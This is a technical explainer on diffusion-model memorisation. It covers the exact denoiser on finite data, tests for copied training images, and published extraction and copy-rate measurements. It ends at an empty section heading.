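# Do diffusion models memorise, interpolate or extrapolate? How to test what a generative model does with finite training data

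## Diffusion models and the exact solution on finite data

A diffusion model learns from a collection of examples, most often images, and generates more items of the same kind by removing noise. During training, a neural network receives examples mixed with random noise and learns to estimate the clean originals. To generate an image, a sampling procedure starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, reducing the noise each time until only an image remains. The technique dates from 2015 and became popular in 2020. The conference tutorial *Diffusion and Flow Matching* (Bertrand and Massias, 2026) describes diffusion and the closely related flow matching as the state of the art for images, audio, video and proteins, and notes that diffusion has recently spread to text.

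The diffusion training problem has an exact solution for any finite training set, and we can write this optimal denoising function in a single line. A sampler that uses it produces only training examples, but trained networks generally produce images that are not in the training set. Whether a network memorises, interpolates or extrapolates depends on how it differs from the exact solution.

### Noise, denoiser and score

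Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, reduced the method to a few parts, and their notation is the easiest to work with. Write y for a clean example. It is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Noising adds to every number an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

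x = y + n, with n drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The number σ is the noise level. When σ is close to zero, x is hard to tell from y, and when it is much larger than the spread of the data, x is effectively pure noise. Karras and colleagues lowered σ from 80 to 0.002 for images whose pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The denoiser is a function D(x; σ) that takes a noisy point and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean example. Training searches for the D with the smallest denoising loss, which is the squared error of the estimate, averaged over examples and over draws of noise:

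average over y and n of ‖D(y + n; σ) − y‖²

When several clean examples could have led to the same noisy point, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is their mean, weighted by how probable each example is given that point. This mean may not resemble any single example. At high noise levels, almost any example could have led to the noisy point, so the best estimate is a blur.

Sampling also needs the score, which is the gradient of log p(x; σ), where p(x; σ) is the smooth density over noisy points produced by adding noise at level σ to the whole data distribution. The score points in the direction in which this density increases fastest, and it can be computed directly from the denoiser's output.

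score(x; σ) = (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

The score therefore points from the noisy input towards the denoiser's estimate, so a network that has learned either one can be used to compute the other.

Deterministic sampling starts from a random point at the highest noise level and follows the equation dx/dσ = (x − D(x; σ))/σ as σ falls to zero. A computer takes it in finite steps. In the simplest scheme, a step from σ to a lower level σ′ is

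x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x; σ)

Halving the noise level moves the point halfway to the current estimate. The estimate then changes, because it depends on both the point and the noise level, so the next step goes in a slightly different direction. A single step from the highest noise level to σ = 0 would land on the blur; the detail comes from many small corrections. Karras and colleagues used a somewhat better step rule and needed 35 network evaluations per image on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The only randomness in this sampler is in the starting point. Stochastic samplers also add fresh noise along the way, and in principle they give the same distribution of outputs. Flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to data, is equivalent to diffusion for our purposes.

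### Four things a model can do with its data

Suppose the training set consists of drawings of fish. Some have stripes, some have spots, and none has both. Each drawing is plotted as a point, with its number of stripes on the horizontal axis and its number of spots on the vertical axis. The o's are training examples, and the other letters are outputs of a model.

```
spots
  3 | o               B
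  2 | o
  1 | o
  0 |     o   M   I   o   o       E
    +--------------------------------  stripes
      0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

Output M lies on top of a training example, the fish with two stripes. This is memorisation, because the output is a near-copy of a particular example. Output I has three stripes, which no training fish has, though some have two and some have four. Filling such a gap is interpolation. Output E has seven stripes, while the training fish have at most five. Continuing a pattern beyond the range of the data in this way is extrapolation. Output B has four stripes and three spots, a new combination of familiar features, which is feature blending. *Generalization Through Variance* (Vastola, 2025) singles out interpolation, extrapolation and feature blending as the behaviours of interest in a model that does more than copy.

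The labels depend on which features are used as axes. A fish with one stripe and one spot fills the gap between the two arms of the picture, but it also combines features that never occurred together. With real images, a researcher has to choose which features to count before the labels mean anything. "Interpolation" also has a different meaning in supervised learning, where a network learns to predict an output from an input. There it means a fit that passes exactly through every training point, which in a diffusion model leads to copying.

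We can say which of the outputs I, E and B are correct only if we know the rule that produced the drawings. If the rule were "between one and five stripes, or between one and three spots", output I would be correct, and E and B would be wrong. Researchers who build small artificial datasets write such a rule themselves and can check outputs against it, but photographs have no known rule. Vastola says that the smooth distribution behind CIFAR-10, or behind the handwritten digits of MNIST, exists only in a "Platonic" sense. Each dataset is finite, and countless smooth distributions fit it but differ in what they predict between the training images. Vastola therefore asks only whether a model has learned a distribution plausibly like a smoothed version of the training set.

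*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) defines the fidelity of a model's outputs by reference to a true data distribution, and much of the theory assumes that one exists. The collecting procedure itself arguably defines a distribution, and held-out images, which come from the same source but are kept out of training, are further draws from it. Held-out images can expose a model whose outputs are far off as a group, but they are little help in judging a single new image. In a space of thousands of dimensions, no held-out image is likely to lie near the new one, so its absence from the held-out set doesn't show whether the source could have produced it. Since nobody can evaluate the distribution, the tester is in practice in much the same position as if it did not exist.

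### The exact denoiser

The optimum of the training loss, by contrast, leaves no doubt at all. Let the training set hold n examples y₁, …, yₙ, each equally likely to come up during training. At a fixed noise level the loss is

L(D) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ‖D(x; σ) − yᵢ‖² N(x; yᵢ, σ²I) dx

where N(x; yᵢ, σ²I) is the density of noisy copies of example i, a Gaussian bump centred on yᵢ. The derivation in *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) takes only two steps from here. If D can be any function whatever, its value at one noisy point x places no restriction on its value at another, so the integral is smallest when D minimises the integrand at every x separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x; σ) to zero gives

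Σᵢ N(x; yᵢ, σ²I) (D(x; σ) − yᵢ) = 0

and rearranging gives D(x; σ) as an average of the examples. The constant in front of each Gaussian is the same and cancels, which leaves

D(x; σ) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − yⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights are positive and add up to one. Each falls off with the squared distance between the noisy point and the example, divided by twice the squared noise level. The weight wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy copy of example i, given the training set and the noise level. Putting this D into the formula for the score gives the empirical score, which is the score of the noised training set.

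Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, prove the same result for the score and for any positive weighting of the noise levels in the loss. This weighting, which practitioners put much effort into choosing, can change which errors a network of limited capacity makes, but it doesn't change the optimum. They also find that the exact model still returns training samples when it is conditioned on information such as a class label.

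Suppose there are three training examples on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, and a noisy point at x = 0.6. The squared distances from the noisy point to the examples are 2.56, 0.36 and 0.16. At noise level 1, the three exponentials are exp(−1.28) = 0.278, exp(−0.18) = 0.835 and exp(−0.08) = 0.923, which sum to 2.036. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.137, 0.410 and 0.453. The estimate is the weighted average of the training examples, 0.453 − 0.137, or about 0.32.

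| Noise level σ | Weight on −1 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Exact denoiser D(0.6; σ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.410 | 0.453 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 0.92 | +8.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | +40 |

At noise level 1 the point could have come from any of the three examples, so the estimate is a weighted average near the middle of the data. At 0.2 the example at −1 has almost no weight and the one at 1 has most of it. By 0.1 the estimate equals the nearest example to four decimal places. The score changes sign between the first two rows and then grows quickly, because the gap between the point and its estimate is divided by σ². Karras and colleagues show the same transition on CIFAR-10, where the output of the exact denoiser approaches the mean of the dataset as the noise level rises.

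Even the exact solution has a nonzero loss. At noise level 1, the exact denoiser outputs 0.32 for the point 0.6. This is wrong whichever training example the point came from, and the expected squared error there is about 0.49, the lowest any function can achieve. A trained model's loss therefore means little unless it is compared with the loss of the exact solution.

### Why sampling ends on an example

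The point moves as the noise level falls during sampling, so the table alone does not determine where a run ends. A run that starts at 0.6 with σ = 1 and follows the sampling equation exactly first drifts inwards, to about 0.52 at σ = 0.5, because the estimate is nearer the centre than the point is. It is back at 0.58 at σ = 0.2, then reaches 0.78 at σ = 0.1, 0.89 at σ = 0.05, and 1 as the noise vanishes. A run that starts at 0.57 ends at 0 instead, because the dividing point between runs that end at 0 and runs that end at 1 is close to 0.58 at σ = 1. Every start except the dividing points ends at −1, 0 or 1, and starts at a very high noise level split almost equally among the three.

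Baptista and colleagues prove the general version. They divide the space into cells, each containing the points nearer to one training example than to any other, and show that deterministic sampling with the empirical score ends on training examples. The proof covers both common ways of adding noise, the plain addition described above and a variant that also shrinks the example as the noise grows. Vastola illustrates the mechanism with just two examples, at μ and −μ, for which the exact denoiser is μ tanh(μx/σ²). Its output is clearly between the two examples only in a strip around the midpoint whose half-width is roughly σ²/μ. Reducing the noise level tenfold makes the strip a hundred times narrower. Outside the strip, the estimate is almost exactly one example or the other.

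A real sampler takes finite steps and may stop at a small positive noise level, so its outputs may not match training examples exactly. In the three-point example, a sampler at 0.6 that jumps from σ = 0.2 straight to zero lands on 0.92, which is not a training example. The same jump from σ = 0.1 lands on 1.00. Li, Lin and Yu (2026) bound this effect in *A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models* for a family of models that includes diffusion and flow matching. With the exact solution and a step size h, the distance from the output to the nearest training example shrinks at least as fast as the square root of h, with high probability, provided the path stays clear of the boundaries between examples. A stochastic sampler adds Gaussian noise around the chosen example. Such outputs are slightly noisy or blurred copies of training examples and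 hardly count as new.

In supervised learning, a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well on new inputs, which theorists call benign overfitting. Large networks can fit every training label exactly, even when the labels are randomly assigned, yet similar networks trained on true labels still generalise. Marion and Wu argue that this is impossible for diffusion models, because a model that fully fits its training set cannot produce novel samples.

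A training set of n labelled inputs fixes a classifier's output only at those inputs. The architecture and training procedure determine the rest, sometimes well. In denoising, by contrast, Gaussian noise spreads every example over the whole space, so every possible noisy point is a training input with one best output, and the exact solution leaves nothing for a helpful bias to determine. An actual training run, however, rarely samples some of these points. At noise level 0.1 in the three-point example, the midpoint 0.5 lies five standard deviations from the nearest training examples, and a noisy copy of the example at 0 lands beyond it about once in 3.5 million draws. The loss still determines the best output there, but gives it so little weight that a network may never learn it.

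### How much data the exact solution needs

A large enough training set might make this harmless. If examples were dense everywhere, the run would single out one of them only at the very end, when the image was complete except for invisible detail. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) calculates how large the set would have to be. The calculation assumes that the examples come from a true underlying distribution and that the model has learned the empirical score exactly. It uses methods from statistical physics that apply when both the number of examples n and the dimension d are large.

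Sampling then passes through three regimes. At the highest noise levels, the point wanders at random. Next it settles into one broad class of the data, such as horses rather than cars, without heading for any particular horse. In the final regime, it collapses onto one training example. Before this collapse, the noised training set and the noised true distribution are practically the same, so the exact solution behaves like a perfect model of the true distribution. *The Statistical Thermodynamics of Generative Diffusion Models* explains this intuitively by noting that the noise level can be too high to distinguish individual training points. Copying happens only in the final regime, so it matters at what noise level that regime begins.

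A volume argument gives the answer. In high dimension, almost all noisy copies of an example lie close to a sphere of radius σ√d around it. At high noise the n balls overlap and together cover the whole region that noisy data from the true distribution would occupy. At low noise they are islands. Collapse sets in where the total volume of the balls equals the volume of the region. Suppose the data form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s in every direction. Noise widens the cloud to √(s² + σ²), and the two volumes are equal when

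n σ^d = (s² + σ²)^(d/2)

which gives a collapse noise level of

σ_c = s / √(n^(2/d) − 1)

This is the formula of Biroli and colleagues for Gaussian data, rewritten in terms of the noise level. Because of the exponent 2/d, the collapse noise level falls very slowly with n when d is large. For the CIFAR-10 training images, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so the collapse noise level is about 12 times the spread of the data. A sampling run would be heading towards one training image while that image was still hidden by noise. A hundred times as many images would lower the collapse noise level only to 10 times the spread. Lowering it to the spread of the data would take 2 to the power 1,536 images, a number with 463 digits. The exact solution ends on a training example for any finite dataset, and a dataset that grows exponentially with dimension only delays the collapse until the noise level is too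 low for it to matter.

These figures are far too pessimistic for real images, which do not fill all 3,072 dimensions. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so realistic images probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) repeats the calculation for such data and finds that the required number of samples grows as e^p, where p is the dimension of the manifold rather than of the pixel space. If we ignore constants, p = 10 would require about 22,000 examples and p = 30 about ten trillion. Whether this growth is prohibitive for photographs depends on their value of p, which nobody knows precisely. The calculation covers simple linear manifolds and is not fully rigorous, so these numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

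Biroli and colleagues also tested the theory on trained networks. They took two classes at a time from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and trained networks with far more parameters than the data required. During sampling they copied the current point, continued sampling from both copies with separate random noise, and recorded how often both ended on the same training image. That frequency rose from zero to one around the noise level the theory predicts. The training sets had only 2,000 images for ImageNet and 200 for LSUN, because with more images the networks were not expressive enough to represent the exact score at low noise levels. The experiment is good evidence for the theory when a network fits its data exactly, and it suggests how quickly networks stop doing so as the data grow.

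### What follows for testing

Li and colleagues extend their bound to networks that deviate from the exact solution. The distance between an output and its nearest training example is then at most the term due to step size plus a term that grows with the error the network accumulates along the sampling path. A network with little accumulated error therefore has to copy. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, a survey by Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), concludes that trained networks generalise because of "what they fail to fit". Researchers disagree about why networks fail to fit the exact solution. Proposed causes include noisy training targets, architecture and the length of training.

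Anything new in a diffusion model's output, apart from the grain and blur of a coarse sampler, therefore comes from a departure from the exact solution. Not every departure is useful, since a network that returned static for every input would also depart from the exact solution. The direction of the departure determines whether the model fills a gap, blends features or produces garbage. A tester can observe this direction by comparing the network's output with the exact denoiser's at any noisy point. The exact denoiser needs no training, and its output at each point can be computed with a pass through the training set.

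## Testing for copies of training examples

A network close to the exact solution returns near-copies of its training examples, so a tester can begin by searching for them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Generate many samples. A model that takes text also needs a choice of prompts.
2. Search the training set for the nearest match to each sample.
3. Choose the space in which to measure nearness, which can be raw pixel values or the output of a network built to recognise copied pictures.
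4. Set a threshold that a match must pass to count as a copy.
5. Calibrate by running the same search on held-out data, which the model cannot have copied.

### Pixels and copy-detection features

The simplest distance is the root-mean-square difference between the pixel values of two images, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) counted 512-by-512-pixel images as copies if they were within 0.15 of a training image. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG gives a distance of about 0.02 from the original. Shifting the image slightly or changing its colours gives a much larger distance, though a viewer would still recognise the copy.

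Copy-detection features tolerate such changes better. The usual choice is SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a network that turns an image into a vector, or list of numbers, and is trained to give similar vectors to an image and altered versions of it. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the images have nothing in common.

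Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared ten image networks on ten collections, five of which they built by planting parts of one picture in another. On one of these five, made by pasting objects from photographs into other images, SSCD reached a mean average precision of 67 out of 100, while CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reached 20. Mean average precision measures how near the top of the search results the true source appears. Features that capture what a picture shows are poor at detecting copying because they are similar even for two different photographs of castles.

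### Two rules for calling an output a copy

Under the ratio rule, an output counts as copied if its nearest training example is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Because the rule compares two distances, the tester doesn't have to choose a fixed distance in advance. The rule comes from *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2023). *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rule and describes the one-third threshold as an empirical value that agrees with human judgement.

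If the nearest training image is at distance 2 from an output and the second nearest is at distance 9, the ratio is 2/9, or 0.22, and the output counts as a copy. If a duplicate of the nearest image is then added to the training set, the two smallest distances are both 2, the ratio is 1, and the same output no longer counts as a copy. Collections gathered from the web contain many duplicates, so the rule fails on the images that models are most likely to copy.

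Nasr and colleagues replaced the second distance with half the mean distance to the 50 nearest training images. They divided the distance to the nearest training image by this value and called an output a copy when the result was abnormally low. The table shows both measures for the example above and two harder cases.

| Training images nearest to the output | Nearest ÷ second nearest | Nearest ÷ half the mean of the 50 nearest |
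|---|---|---|
| One at distance 2, the others at 9 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Two duplicates at 2, the others at 9 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Fifty duplicates at 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Fifty different blue skies at 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Averaging the distances still detects a copy when the training set contains one duplicate of the image, but not when it contains fifty. The last two rows of the table have identical distances, although the output is a copy in one and just another blue sky in the other. Removing duplicates before the search distinguishes the two cases, because only one of the fifty duplicates is left while all fifty skies remain.

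Images of skies make fixed pixel cutoffs unreliable. When Nasr and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 with a strict cutoff of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. One harmless sky image was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about the same distance from many others. A real copy was 0.07 from its source, but more than 0.2 from almost every other training image. Any fixed cutoff high enough to catch the copy would also flag the harmless image.

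The other common rule sets a cutoff on the cosine similarity between SSCD features. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, count an output as copied if its similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6, and estimate the share of copies from 10,000 samples. Duplicates in the training set don't affect this test, because it uses only the closest match. The cutoff is a convention. Zhang and colleagues note that pairs above 0.4 already look very similar, Somepalli and colleagues used 0.5 to pick out copies, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reserves the label "highly memorized" for scores above 0.7, so copy rates from papers with different cutoffs are not comparable. The same cutoff also means different things for datasets of different sizes, because adding training images can raise an output's highest similarity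 but never lower it.

### Calibrating with held-out data

Any match between an output and a held-out image is a coincidence, so if the held-out set is as large as the training set, the number of held-out matches estimates how many of the training matches are coincidences too. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) applied this test to small diffusion models they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They drew 500 samples from each model and counted a sample as a copy if it lay within a quarter of the typical spacing between neighbouring real images.

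| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Distinct training images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000, with three times as much training | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is weaker than it looks, because the search covered only 2,000 of the 50,000 training images.

To test whether a model favours its training images by more than chance, Majhi and Bagchi pool the training and held-out images, relabel them at random 199 times, and recompute the difference between the two sets each time. If the model treats both sets alike, the true labelling should look like any random one. For the models trained on 100, 200 and 500 images, no random relabelling gave as large a difference as the true one. The test is exact when the training and held-out images were split at random from one pool. Large web-trained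 models have no such split, so the tester has to assume that the two sets come from the same distribution.

The threshold still matters after calibration. Majhi and Bagchi examined 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, 11 of them diffusion models. A nearest-neighbour test, which checked only whether outputs lay nearer to training images than to held-out ones, flagged seven, whereas a count restricted to near-duplicates flagged none. An overfitted model can fail the first test without reproducing any of its training images. The restricted count was also more sensitive to real copying. It detected ten copies planted among 500 samples in every trial, while the nearest-neighbour test needed about fifty.

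Tests that prompt a model with training captions need a different control. An output generated from a training image's caption resembles that image partly because the caption describes it. Majhi and Bagchi ranked each image against random ones by similarity to the outputs from its own caption, and this falsely flagged 596 of 2,365 control images that the model had not memorised. The sound comparison is with control images, each scored by its similarity to the outputs from its own caption.

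### Copies of part of an image

Somepalli and colleagues count an output as replicated if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as flips or shifts. A whole-image distance can miss this. For example, if an output combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another, and the two photographs are far apart, the output cannot be close to both, because the distance between the photographs is at most the sum of their distances to the output. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also split each image's features into chunks, compared corresponding chunks, and kept the best match.

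A model may also copy most of a training image and vary the rest. In *TACO*, Gu, Wang and Wang (2026) show a Stable Diffusion prompt whose outputs keep the copied content while the wall colour changes from one sample to the next. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls such copies template verbatims. To detect them, a tester has to retrieve the source image and mask the part that varies. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4, and reports that templates survive even in systems whose developers removed duplicates from the training data. Many training images can share one layout without being duplicates of each other, so a filter that compares whole images may keep them all. The ratio rule also fails on templates, because the second nearest training image is often another instance of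 the same template.

Majhi and Bagchi had the same difficulty with Stable Diffusion 2. They confirmed no copies when they compared outputs with the one image that belonged to each prompt. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some image in their candidate list, and when they compared each prompt's outputs with all the candidates, they detected copying for 189 of 197 prompts.

### What the first large searches found

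In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues trained small models on photographs of celebrities and of flowers. Their baseline was the similarity between each training image and its nearest neighbour in the rest of the training set. With 300 celebrity photographs, most outputs were far closer to a training image than training images were to one another. With 3,000 photographs there were few blatant copies, and with the full 30,000 the two sets of scores largely overlapped. The team also drew 1,000 samples from each of 100 classes of an existing ImageNet model. No similarity score exceeded 0.65, and they found no exact copies among the highest-scoring samples they inspected.

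Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model, copied some of its training images. Somepalli and colleagues prompted it with 9,000 random captions from its training data, and about 170 outputs, or 1.88 per cent, scored above 0.5 for similarity to their nearest match. Some copied both an object and its background, others only the background. In the cases they examined, the match was never the image whose caption was the prompt. The phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced a particular sofa from the training data in about a fifth of outputs. The search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6 per cent of the training set, so 1.88 per cent is probably too low. The model reproduced *The Scream*, which was in the training data but outside the part they searched.

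Nasr and colleagues looked for near-exact copies in the same model. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each, for a total of 175 million. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they flagged a prompt if at least ten of its 500 outputs were nearly identical. To compare two images, they split each into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of corresponding tiles, so that a shared grey background alone would not count as a match. They then checked the flagged outputs against the training set and found 94 images copied to within the 0.15 cutoff. Inspecting the outputs by eye raised the total to 109.

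One group found copying in nearly 2 per cent of outputs from random captions, and the other found it for about 0.03 per cent of captions chosen for their duplicated images. Much of the difference comes from how they defined copying. The first group could count a recycled background as a copy, while the second required an almost complete copy that appeared in at least 2 per cent of a prompt's samples.

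Both studies found that models were more likely to copy duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues saw little copying of images with fewer than about 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although their choice of prompts favoured duplicated images. Somepalli and colleagues found that a random training image had 11.6 duplicates on average, while those the model copied closely had 34.1. The exact denoiser would also favour duplicated images, since an image that appears m times carries m times the weight. Models can copy images that aren't duplicated, however, as the model trained on 300 photographs shows. Duplication also matters only when it is uneven, because duplicating every image a thousand times doesn't change the optimum.

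Isolated images are also vulnerable to copying. In the exact solution, an example with no close neighbours dominates the weighted average at a higher noise level than one with many. Nasr and colleagues ranked images by their average distance to their 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP features and tried to extract the most isolated ones. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen also copied more of the duplicated images than Stable Diffusion did, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

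"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" also reports a test on 16 small models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10 and sampled about 65,000 times. By the 50-neighbour measure, the roughly one million outputs included copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5 per cent of the dataset.

### Measurements on newer models

Testers can search only the training data they can access, which rules out many commercial systems, and some recent studies still examine older public models. Majhi and Bagchi audited Stable Diffusion v1.4 using MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger known copies. Only 61 of its source images were still online. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 5 per cent, the audit confirmed copying for 36 of the 61 when it used the median similarity of each image's outputs, and for 46 when it used the maximum, which also picks up occasional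 copies. Only 39 of the 1,826 outputs were copies at the pixel level, and the others mostly reproduced the layout. Because the model was already known to copy all 61 images, these counts measure the audit's sensitivity, not how often the model copies in ordinary use.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that near-exact copying is much rarer in newer image models trained on deduplicated data, and it studies only templates for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of 500 known prompts for v1.4 and 219 for v2.0. Further training can bring copying back. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that when Stable Diffusion v2.1 was fine-tuned in one run, the outputs' similarity to their nearest training images had doubled by the end, and some samples were replicas.

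*Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts a generated video as copied if the highest SSCD similarity between any of its frames and any training frame is above 0.4. Compared with human labels on 1,000 videos, this test had an F1 of 0.92, against 0.81 for an earlier score that required every frame to match. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and is at most 1. The paper measures copied motion separately, from the movement of pixels between successive frames. Camera pans and still scenes caused many false matches, as blue skies do in photographs, and filtering them out raised F1 for motion from 0.63 to 0.87.

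| Video model | Outputs with copied content | Outputs with copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| LaVie | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | 45.0% | 23.8% |

The first four models take text, and Chen and colleagues tried to provoke copying by prompting them with captions of the 500 most duplicated videos in WebVid-10M, a public collection. RaMViD takes no prompts, so its 45 per cent is the rate for ordinary samples. It also trained on a much smaller collection. LaVie and the two VideoCrafter models also trained on private data that Chen and colleagues could not search.

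Few developers of music generators measure copying, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). In audio diffusion models, copying increases as the training set shrinks. Comparing spectrograms, which chart a sound's frequencies over time, detects it more reliably than searching with audio features. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues asked listeners to judge matches that several detectors had found for MixAudio, a generator that predicts audio tokens. CLAP, a general-purpose audio network, flagged 31 instrumental parts generated from training material, and listeners judged all 31 unrelated to their supposed sources. A detector built to recognise different versions of the same work flagged 34, one of which was a substantial copy of music the user had not supplied as input. MixAudio's results are weak evidence about diffusion models,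 but Somepalli and colleagues found a similar failure in CLAP's image counterpart.

### Storing an example and producing it

If a search of a model's outputs finds a training example, the model has stored it, but a search that finds none does not rule out memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a procedure tests only certain prompts and can miss memorisation that other prompts would have revealed. Somepalli and colleagues likewise note that someone might reconstruct training data from a model that would never produce it by accident.

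*Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes the extraction rate, the fraction of target images that appear at least once in the outputs, from the copying rate, the fraction of outputs that are copies. There, the extraction rate fell from 100 to 6.7 per cent when the number of other images of the same class rose from 25 to 400, with each target still repeated four times. The two rates can differ in a single model. Majhi and Bagchi's model trained on 200 images had a copying rate of 80 per cent, but 72 of the 200 images never appeared in its 500 samples. More samples might have revealed some of them.

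The number of samples also limits what a test can show when it finds no copies. If none of n independent samples is a copy, the true copying rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which is 0.6 per cent for 500 samples and 0.03 per cent for 10,000. A service that generated ten million images a day at a copying rate of 0.03 per cent would still produce 3,000 copies daily. The CIFAR-10 models of Nasr and colleagues produced one new training image per 819 samples. At a copying rate of one in 819, a test with 500 samples would find no copies slightly more than half the time.

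Nasr and colleagues also found evidence that these small models retain traces of images they did not reproduce. A test based on the denoising loss correctly identified 71 per cent of training images while mislabelling 1 per cent of other images as training images. That is far more than the 2.5 per cent the researchers extracted, though a trace that identifies an image may not be enough to rebuild it.

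Gu and colleagues also found that even random labels on the training images can greatly increase copying. Developers can suppress copies by altering the prompt or its processing during sampling, without changing the network's weights. Majhi and Bagchi tested such methods on the 36 images that their audit had confirmed. The audit still confirmed 11 when the prompt included random words, but none under a method that adjusts the prompt's internal representation. However, the fixed 0.5 cutoff flagged 21 images under that method's standard setting and 9 under a stronger one, because some of their outputs were still copies. Running the model without the adjustment restores its original behaviour.

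## Judging novelty and quality without a known true distribution

A search for copies measures only novelty. A model that returned random static would pass it, because static resembles no training image, even though its output has no fidelity. Marion and Wu therefore treat novelty and fidelity as separate quantities. Under this distinction, a model that replays its training set has high fidelity but no novelty.

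Fidelity is harder to measure than novelty because it depends on the true distribution, which nobody can evaluate. Researchers usually compare a large set of outputs with a large set of real images instead.

### What FID measures

To compute FID, a tester passes every image through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. The tester then takes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers, once for the generated images (g) and once for a reference set of real ones (r). The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula is

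FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^(1/2))

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the outputs have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the reference images have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A value of zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Individual images play no part in the comparison, so FID cannot register that an output and a reference image are identical.

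Testers usually compute FID on CIFAR-10 by comparing 50,000 outputs with the 50,000 training images. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, point out that a "copycat" model, which outputs the training images, gets a FID of 0 this way. When they used 10,000 held-out images as the reference instead, the copycat still beat the best real models. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), which analysed a competition with more than 11,000 submissions, found that copying training images was strongly correlated with better FID scores.

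FID is also an imperfect measure of fidelity. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from the outputs of 41 generators and collected 207,000 responses. On three of the four image collections, people mistook diffusion models' outputs for real images more often than those of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator trained against a classifier that learns to tell generated images from real ones. FID often ranked the GANs higher. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels, largely removed the disagreement. With any choice of features, however, a model that copied its training set would still score perfectly against that set.

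### Why held-out images do not help

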